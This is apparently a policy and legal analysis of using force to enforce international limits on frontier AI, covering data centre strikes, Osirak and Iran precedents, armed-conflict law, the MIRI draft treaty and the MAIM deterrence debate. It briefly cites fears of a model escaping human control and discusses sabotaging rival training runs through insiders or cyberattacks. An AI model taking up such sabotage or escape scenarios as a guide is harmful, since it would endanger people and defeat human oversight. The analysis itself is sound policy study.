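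The delay from destroying a data centre depends on the saved snapshot of the model and on what other chips the developer has. For rebuilding times, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites Epoch AI's figures of about 4 months for the fastest frontier data centre completed so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site.

| What the developer still has | Time to finish the run |
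|---|---|
| No snapshot, and must rebuild the centre | About 13 months |
| A snapshot, and must rebuild the centre | A little over 12 months |
| No snapshot, but 100,000 H100s elsewhere | 289 days |
| A snapshot and 100,000 H100s elsewhere | 72 days |
| A snapshot and 10,000 H100s elsewhere | About 2 years, so rebuilding is faster |

Without the attack, the run would have finished in another ten days. Bombing would delay it by about a year if the developer had nothing else, but by only about nine weeks if the developer had a recent snapshot and a seventh as many chips at another site. If the run had already finished, the strike would only reduce how many people could use the model at once.

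The 12-month estimate also assumes that the owner can buy replacement chips. The owner lost 700,000 chips, equal to about a third of the TPU shipments Epoch AI reported for a single quarter of 2026, so a rich company could probably replace them on an open market. Most countries couldn't replace them under a working embargo. Bombing and chip controls are therefore much more useful together than separately.

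Improvements in training methods during the delay help the developer. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds in a year, the developer can achieve what it originally planned with about 230,000 chips. It could spread these over several smaller sites, which are quicker to build and harder to find.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, provides a real example of an attack on commercial data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that drones hit sites of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the early hours of 1 March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

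Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported that drones directly struck two of its three zones in the Emirates, while the third kept running with some disruption. In Bahrain, a drone exploded close enough to damage the infrastructure. Firefighting also caused water damage at some sites.

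The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes an early AWS estimate that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. At the same time, several large Emirati banks had trouble with their apps and telephone services, though it was unclear whether the AWS damage was the cause.

The early estimate proved far too optimistic. Six months later, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible.

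A few drones can close a data centre for at least half a year, even when its owner is one of the world's richest companies. The war made repairs harder, so the same damage might take less time to fix in a peaceful country. Only data without a copy elsewhere was lost permanently. An AI developer that expected an attack would keep a copy of its model elsewhere, whereas a small hospital or shop might not have backed up its data. The strikes therefore probably did more harm to unprepared customers than they would have done to a determined violator.

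### Osirak and other attacks on nuclear programmes

Past attacks on nuclear facilities provide longer-term evidence on whether force delays a program. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It also notes that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had found them satisfactorily applied. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel.

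Historians still disagree about what the raid achieved. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later. Her 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had wanted the reactor to learn skills it could later use in a more suitable reactor free of inspections. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein decided after the raid to increase the programme's funding and number of scientists tenfold.

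Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991, as defenders of the raid can point out, and nobody can know what it would have done with an intact reactor. But Israel had destroyed a site that inspectors regularly visited, and they failed to find Iraq's new programme. If an enforcer bombed a company's openly declared data centre, the host government might likewise start a secret project, guarded by soldiers and with no customers to satisfy.

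The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that some attacks set programmes back. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they point to conditions that helped. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had each concentrated their facilities in one place that the attacker knew about. Both countries also depended on foreign help, and France refused to assist Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1981 raid on Osirak. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies did much worse because they didn't know about many of Iraq's sites.

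A gigawatt data centre meets these conditions surprisingly well, though a finished model meets none of them. The data centre stands in one place, is visible to satellites, and depends on chips from a few suppliers who might stop selling.

The Belfer Center brief suggests that results also depend on how advanced a programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered every step can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent afterwards. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are so few cases that they would hardly support a stronger claim. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. If the pattern holds for AI, force would work best against newcomers and worst against the countries that already lead the field, which have trained engineers and plenty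 of data centres.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Iraq's had been, and the attacks on it were much larger. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June, and American forces hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors from Iran at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's November 2026 report.

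The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). That delay of at least sixteen months is longer than Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012, when they expected that Iran would be able to rebuild fairly quickly. However, Grossi's statement covers only the damaged sites, and his inspectors can't look for new ones.

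The uranium is a bigger problem. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons designers prefer. That stockpile contained roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. By November 2026 they had not seen it for almost a year and a half, and Iran had not told them where it was.

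Iran may also have an intact enrichment plant. It declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the IAEA has never inspected the plant and doesn't know its exact location or condition. Diplomats suspect it is in tunnels that the strikes targeted.

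Attempts to restore access have mostly failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement over that November. Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war of 2026. In June 2026 Grossi said that an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran gave his inspectors access (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026), but Tehran had indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in the following autumn quarter.

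Grossi told the Council that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, but he did not claim that it had. Governments now have to guess what has happened to material that inspectors used to measure. Negotiation had earlier dealt with the same kind of material more successfully. In December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, a ship carried more than 11 tonnes of Iran's low-enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could check what was left.

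A developer's data centres resemble Iran's enrichment plants, and its model weights resemble Iran's missing uranium. Enforcement would probably be harder against an AI developer, because Iran can't copy its uranium and would have to process it further, while a developer that survived an attack could copy its weights and use them as they are. It would also have a strong reason to keep out inspectors who might find the copies.

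### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict limits what each side may attack, whatever legal grounds either had for using force. Most of the rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most governments accept its basic rules as binding on everyone.

An attacker may target only military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that helps an army choose targets would meet the first condition. A company's data centre that trains a commercial model probably wouldn't, even if a treaty bans the training. A Security Council mandate may permit force against a country, but it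 doesn't by itself make a civilian building a military objective.

Enforcers might argue that a superintelligent model is bound to have military uses. That argument would be more credible if the army were funding the model. The legal case for bombing a data centre is also weaker if the developer can run a copy of the model elsewhere, because the attack would then bring little advantage. The same legal test applies to Iran's attacks on AWS, so Amazon's work for the American military would matter only if the buildings attacked contributed to military action.

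Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Most lawyers accept that military use can make the whole building a military objective unless its parts are clearly separate. The attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Suppose 5% of the servers in the gigawatt centre handle hospital records and bank payments. The attacker should consider both the staff in the building and patients, even hundreds of kilometres away, who could foreseeably die because their hospital lost its records. A day without card payments matters much less, and many lawyers would not count mere inconvenience at all.

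It is less clear whether the law protects data. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" and so lacks the protection of civilian property. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, arguing that a medical file should not lose protection just because a hospital stores it on a server instead of on paper.

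Under the rule, patients' deaths can be weighed only against a military advantage that is concrete and direct. Someone who fears human extinction may think no number of deaths could be excessive by comparison, but a forecast that a model might one day escape human control, which experts dispute, is difficult to fit into that test. The drafters of the 1977 rules were thinking of bridges and arms factories, and a court could well decide that preventing such a disaster isn't a military advantage at all.

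Attackers must also do everything feasible to check what the target is. They must choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and give an effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances don't permit it. If a cyber operation would stop a training run as well as bombs would, they should normally prefer it. Cutting the electricity can endanger many more people than bombing, though it may look milder. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the Emirates on 17 May 2026, and that the plant then needed diesel generators for backup power.

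The host also has duties, including keeping military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible. A government that put a military training run in a data centre that stores hospital records would make that duty hard to meet, but the attacker would still have to consider the harm to patients.

The people who build the models are generally civilians, and targeting civilians is illegal. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but many lawyers think that designing a weapon doesn't make a scientist a lawful target.

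### When the host has nuclear weapons

Fear of retaliation has not usually stopped states from attacking nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* studied cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states attacked when they saw the threat as serious enough, and accepted serious consequences. But none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered striking China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but neither did so.

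This matters more for AI than it did for Osirak, because a strike on a large data centre is likely to be a strike on a nuclear power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, together control about 90% of AI computing power.

Such a strike would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days, including on air bases, before agreeing to a ceasefire. Neither used nuclear weapons. But a four-day conflict between countries with long experience of limited clashes is weak evidence about what would follow an attack on the most valuable industrial site in America or China.

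The host might misread the attack. Its radar operators can see missiles approaching but can't be sure what they carry or whether more will follow. If the data centre also runs military systems, its loss could look like the start of a campaign to blind the host's forces. A cyber operation carries a similar risk because investigators who find an intruder in the power grid can't easily tell whether the intruder wants to stop one computing cluster or black out the country. Direct communication between the two governments would help, but a warning early enough to prevent a mistake might also give the developer time to move its model elsewhere.

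The host might also escalate even if it fully understood the attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to major non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilian infrastructure. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, though some outsiders doubt that it would keep this promise if it were losing a major war. A government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world may think that preventing the loss of its main project is worth a very large risk.

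Repeated strikes would add to the danger. If the developer rebuilt within a year of each strike, the enforcer might have to strike ten times in ten years. If each strike had, for illustration, a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the total chance would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

Even a country without nuclear weapons can retaliate outside its borders. Israel's INSS warns in *The Begin Doctrine* that a preventive strike may lead to missile attacks on valuable targets in the attacker's own country, or to all-out war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in two neighbouring states within about a day. A coalition that bombed a data centre would have to protect its own data centres, and its members might have far more of them than the country they attacked.

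## The use of force without a Security Council mandate

A coalition that accepted these risks would also need a legal basis for its attack. If a permanent member vetoed a mandate, the coalition would have to find another basis or openly break the law.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other's territory or political independence. The ban covers almost any attack on foreign soil, however limited its aim. Apart from action by the Security Council, the main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that exercises this right must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

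### Self-defence before an attack

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River by night and boarded the American steamer Caroline, which had been supplying rebels in Canada. They set the ship on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain would also have to show that it had done nothing excessive. Britain accepted this test and claimed to have met it.

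Lawyers still apply Webster's test to attacks that have not yet begun. Some read Article 51 literally and reject any self-defence before an armed attack, but many governments accept it if an attack is imminent. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General took that view in 2004 and added that states should bring more distant threats to the Council.

Training a model is not an armed attack, so a forbidden training run is a weak basis for claiming self-defence. A developer who loses control of a model also never meant to attack anyone. The International Court of Justice defined armed attack narrowly in 1986, when it held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country does not amount to one.

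Enforcers have a better argument about timing. Some governments hold that a threat is imminent once the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it, even if the attack would come much later. The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts accepted this view for cyberattacks. A coalition can still stop a training run the day before it finishes by disabling the chips, but a day later the developer may have copies of the model in several countries. However, this argument only concerns how early a state may respond to an attack it has good reason to expect, so it doesn't apply if the danger is an accident.

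A separate doctrine, called necessity, covers accidents. It allows a state to break an obligation in order to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, treats this as an example of necessity. But necessity can't excuse aggression, and bombing a staffed data centre inside another country would be very different from bombing an abandoned ship.

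### Advance consent, regional bodies and the General Assembly

A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory, so it might also agree by treaty to accept them in future. The African Union's founding act of 2000 lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved sending 5,000 troops to Burundi and said it might send them without the government's agreement. Burundi threatened to treat the troops as invaders, and African heads of state dropped the plan about six weeks later.

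Cyprus shows the opposite danger. Under a treaty of 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore the island's constitutional order if they failed to act together. The treaty did not specify whether "action" included armed force. Turkey invoked it when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still in the north. An AI treaty that let any member act alone could give a rival a similar justification for using force. Lawyers also disagree about whether advance consent remains valid if the government objects when the troops arrive.

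Article 53 of the UN Charter requires regional organisations to get the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action, but the Council has sometimes given its approval afterwards. The West African bloc ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia's civil war in August 1990 without a mandate, and the Council commended its efforts two years later. An AI coalition could hope for the same, though a permanent member could veto late approval too. A regional body's claim to act is strongest against its own members. The European Union might act against a secret cluster in a member state, but most of the world's AI chips are outside its territory.

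The UN General Assembly can also act when the Council is blocked. Under its Uniting for Peace resolution of 3 November 1950, it can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call the session, and no veto applies. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council used this procedure, and the Assembly condemned the invasion three days later by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

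That is fast enough even for a short training run, but the Assembly's recommendations aren't binding. The 1950 resolution also mentions armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A training run would normally be a threat to the peace at most, so the resolution doesn't cover an air strike against one. An embargo would be easier to justify. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended that states stop sending arms, oil and strategic materials to China and North Korea. It could recommend the same for AI chips if two-thirds of those voting agreed.

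### Kosovo and the claim of justified illegality

A coalition might decide to act without any of these legal bases, as NATO did in 1999. On 24 March it began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Russia and China would have vetoed a mandate. On 26 March Russia proposed that the Council condemn the bombing, and lost by 12 votes to 3. The bombing lasted 78 days and killed about 500 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. It also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which NATO said was a mistake. Yugoslavia withdrew its forces from Kosovo in June, and the Council then authorised an international force to enter.

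An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that the intervention in Kosovo had been illegal but legitimate. Britain argued that it was lawful because force was the only way to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. Few of Britain's allies adopted this argument as a general rule, and several insisted that the intervention set no precedent.

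Governments that bombed a data centre could make a similar argument, since human extinction would be far worse than a breach of the Charter. They would have weaker evidence than NATO had. Six months before NATO's bombing, the Council had called the situation in Kosovo a threat to peace and security in the region, and foreign monitors had seen the bodies of massacred villagers. The harm from a training run would not have happened yet, and much of the evidence would be secret. Other countries can also reuse the argument. Vladimir Putin cited the bombing of Belgrade on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

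### The MIRI draft's article on Protective Actions

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, which refers to Article 51 of the UN Charter, members would agree in advance that preventing ASI can require pre-emptive self-defence. Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force implicit. They prefer to state it because they think clear threats deter better and written conditions make abuse harder.

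Any member could act alone, without a vote, on "credible evidence" that a state or private group is trying to build ASI or is about to start. This is easier to show than it sounds, because the definitions in Article II would require members to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the draft's training limits is aimed at ASI. That covers a run just above 10^24 FLOP, even though the resulting model would be weaker than many that people already use. Read literally, it also covers an unapproved run just above 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s running at about 40% of their rated speed could finish in 18 days. The response must still be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing a university over a run that small, but the member using force would be the first to judge whether it meets that test.

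Refusing a challenge inspection is not among the violations that justify force. Article XII lists breaches of the rules on training, chip clusters, chip production, monitoring and research, but omits Article X, which covers these inspections. A government that turned inspectors away would break the agreement, but its accuser would still need evidence of a listed violation to justify force. That limit is sensible given what happened in Iraq. Expelling the resident monitors from a declared data centre would be a listed violation, because their presence comes under the rules on monitoring chips.

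Members should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A developer with 10,000 H100s can reach the training limit in about three days, so a government could call almost any such case time-sensitive. The drafters could prevent this by requiring a minimum step even in an emergency, such as a public demand to halt and a few hours to comply.

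The permitted means include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on hardware. They also include disabling "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development", which could mean a power station or a chip factory. The list is not exhaustive, and the article neither permits nor forbids killing researchers. Members must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict would still apply and is stricter. It forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission requires them.

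The limits on war aims are much better. The MIRI draft bars members from using a Protective Action to change a government, take resources, annex territory or occupy it permanently, but does not rule out temporary occupation. The Security Council's 2011 resolution on Libya did not ban regime change.

The draft requires the attacker to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and to promise to stop once those conditions are met. This would help the target tell a limited strike from the start of a war, but only if the statement came quickly. The draft lets the attacker delay the statement until "security permits", and a government that had planted malicious software in a rival's data centre might claim that security never permitted publication. Article 51 of the Charter, on which the draft relies, requires an immediate report to the Council,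 and the draft should repeat that duty.

Force must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the developer verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. None of these conditions requires proof that every copy of a model is gone, which would be impossible to provide. But the United States and China can each veto decisions of the coalition's technical body, so either could block a certificate that would end its own operation.

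Members also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions or treat them as aggression, even when one of their own data centres has been hit. The leaders of the member that was hit would have to decide whether the strike was measured, perhaps within hours and with incomplete information. Few governments would consider themselves bound by the promise if they thought the strike was not measured.

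The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, excessive or badly aimed, it can respond as it would to any other violation, up to recommending Protective Actions against the attacker.

### Two versions of the article

That review depends on which version states adopt. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has nearly identical wording on force in its Article XII but very different institutions.

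| | Paper of November 2025 | Book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | Fifteen members, including the Security Council's permanent five |
| Decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority |
| Who certifies that the activity has ceased | The coalition | A new agency, the International Superintelligence Agency |
| After the review | No further report | Report to a conference of all members |
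| Could the United States or China block a finding against itself? | Yes | No |

Under the paper's rules, the council could not find that an American strike was excessive unless the American member agreed. *Article III* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives each council member one vote and sets the quorum at two-thirds, so a majority could condemn an attack by a great power. This makes the review more meaningful, but it is also harder to imagine the US Senate or the Chinese leadership accepting the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the smaller council and unanimous decisions.

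The website's version also requires force to stop once a body called "AIAI" verifies that the threat is over, but the treaty creates no such body. This drafting slip is more serious in a clause on war than it would be elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for their article, including Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in 2025 and the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. These examples show that states have used force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allowed it. None of the attackers relied on a treaty that authorised such strikes.

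### States that never joined

Both versions also authorise force against non-members, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never agreed to it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-member without its consent.

Suppose the United States, China and 150 other countries joined an agreement to limit frontier AI development, and one country stayed out and built a large cluster. If a member bombed the cluster, that country would have suffered an armed attack. It could lawfully defend itself and ask its allies for help. The members' promise to each other not to call the strike aggression would not bind the country that was bombed.

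If one of those allies belonged to the coalition, it would have promised in one treaty to defend the victim and in the other not to retaliate against the attacker. Article I in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this conflict worse because it requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development in non-member states.

The position of a former member is less clear. Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Because it once agreed to these terms, the coalition would have a better argument against it than against a country that never joined. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and came under UN sanctions after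 its nuclear test in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left, so the example supports going through the Council.

A ban on ASI could eventually become customary law, which forms, usually over years, from what states generally do and accept as binding. The ban could then bind even countries that never signed a treaty, except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. But it would not give states a right to bomb those that broke it.

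The coalition has more freedom if it avoids force. Its members can generally refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to outsiders. They could also take countermeasures against a member that broke the agreement. These are peaceful acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending benefits under another treaty. They have no such right against a non-member, because it has broken no promise to them.

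### The dispute over Yudkowsky's article

Proposals to attack non-members were controversial well before anyone drafted these treaties. On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, responded in TIME magazine to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban instead, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023) reproduces the main passages on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the early objections appeared.

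Some readers took the article as a call for nuclear war. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, went beyond his proposal but had some basis, since he had written that diplomats should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. In replies collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he said that he opposed any first use of nuclear weapons, and that he meant the coalition should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

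Other critics called this incitement to violence. Yudkowsky answered that all law rests on force and that an honest advocate should admit it. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he rejects private attacks, which he distinguishes from state force that people can predict and avoid. He also thinks such attacks would be useless, because if one company closed, others would buy the chips and carry on.

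This is a good answer to the charge that he encourages terrorism, but it doesn't make the air strikes lawful. A country outside the treaty could predict a strike and avoid it by not building the data centre, just as it could avoid an invasion by obeying an ultimatum. A warning doesn't give the attacker a right to use force under the Charter.

On the forum, the commenter David Mathers similarly objected that attacking countries that had never signed a treaty was not a way of enforcing it. Daniel_Eth replied that a country outside the Biological Weapons Convention that flagrantly disregarded it might also face military action, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and called his proposal extraordinary. He cited Osirak as a precedent, although no treaty had authorised that raid and the Security Council condemned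 it. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

He has consistently called for clear warnings, because he thinks both world wars began partly through misunderstandings about who would fight. His later essay argues, for example, that if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or lose it. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues more broadly that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would hesitate to defy a united group of world powers.

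Much of this dispute comes down to how much a strike would reduce the danger. Let Δ be the fall in the probability of extinction, q the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and d the share of humanity that the war would kill. Counting only people now alive, the strike saves lives on average if

Δ > q × d.

If q is 2% and d is one half, a strike has to reduce the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die if anyone builds ASI, would think a single data centre could easily pose that much risk. But the reduction, Δ, depends on what the strike achieves as well as on how dangerous the project is. If the developer has a snapshot and spare chips, or another country would build the same model a year later, a strike might barely change the outcome. Yudkowsky's argument against private attacks, that destroying one site helps only if a ban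 is already working almost everywhere else, applies here too.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals may threaten each other's AI projects even when there is no ban to enforce. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate or destroy it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded, which would discourage both from trying. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

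In a plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, a government trying to stop a rival's AI project would begin with espionage and could then corrupt a training run through an insider or a cyberattack. If that failed, it might attack power plants or bomb data centres, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Under the plan, governments would explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities. In time, rivals could inspect each other's projects and share off-switches for them.

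Under MAIM, both sides could keep building more capable AI systems as long as neither made a bid for dominance, which would not satisfy anyone who thinks ASI is dangerous no matter who controls it. But the same threats could support a cap on AI if the two governments agreed on one.

Deterrence by sabotage also works differently from nuclear deterrence. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked, as does everyone else, and can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project, and the saboteur has to guess what the rival is building. Suppose a government values winning the race at $10 trillion and its project costs $100 billion. If its rivals have a 95% chance of wrecking the project, its expected gain is still $500 billion, five times the cost. Unless the rivals could also inflict other losses, their chance of success would have to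 exceed 99% before the project was no longer worth its cost.

Critics soon found other weaknesses in MAIM. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that it lacks the clear red lines and reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies watching computing power might miss a breakthrough in methods or notice it too late. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted the nuclear analogy and worried about escalation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

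Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think the most important warning sign is AI that carries out AI research with little human help, because progress could then become very fast. They argue that a red line can deter without being exact, as many did during the Cold War. They also think a frontier project would be hard to hide, because it needs huge data centres and many employees, and AI companies guard their secrets poorly. Sabotage could start with quiet cyber operations rather than missiles. They argue that states will have reasons to threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so it would be better to make the arrangement stable.

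The last point is their strongest. Their answer on visibility is weaker because it relies on companies remaining easy to spy on. Those companies need better security to stop criminals and hostile states from stealing their models, and if they get it, rival governments will know less about when to act. The Soviet Union employed around 40,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and Western agencies learned the programme's true scale only from defectors.

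MAIM also has a legal problem because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as attacks. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centre for training a model would probably be breaking the law even if it never attacked. Covert cyber sabotage is harder to classify, especially if it only slows a training run and causes no physical damage.

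### A European deterrent

A 2026 proposal would give more states the power to stop dangerous AI projects. France, the United Kingdom, the European Union or any other willing group would start a coalition that every country could join. They would announce roughly what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene, but leave the exact thresholds ambiguous. The aim is to persuade the public and experts in the United States and China that racing is too dangerous, so that their governments join.

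If this worked, an international organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. At first, it would make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did. Six countries founded the Community in 1951 and put the industries their armies depended on under a common authority. The new organisation could cut off access to chips and models. Participating states could also intervene themselves, through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by acting alone. Their power to intervene is meant to keep the organisation from becoming tyrannical, since they could shut down its projects too.

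The proposal responds to a gap in MAIM. Two countries with equally capable AI would still have reason to race, because the one that uses it more aggressively to automate its factories and laboratories may pull ahead. Concentrating the computers would let monitors see how the models are used as well as how large they are.

European threats of force are harder to believe. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services, but attacking an American data centre would mean attacking the ally on which their defence largely depends. Ambiguous thresholds would let the two governments back down without embarrassment, but would also create the kind of misunderstanding that Yudkowsky wants to avoid. Europe could more believably threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines, because the Dutch government can stop exports without using force.

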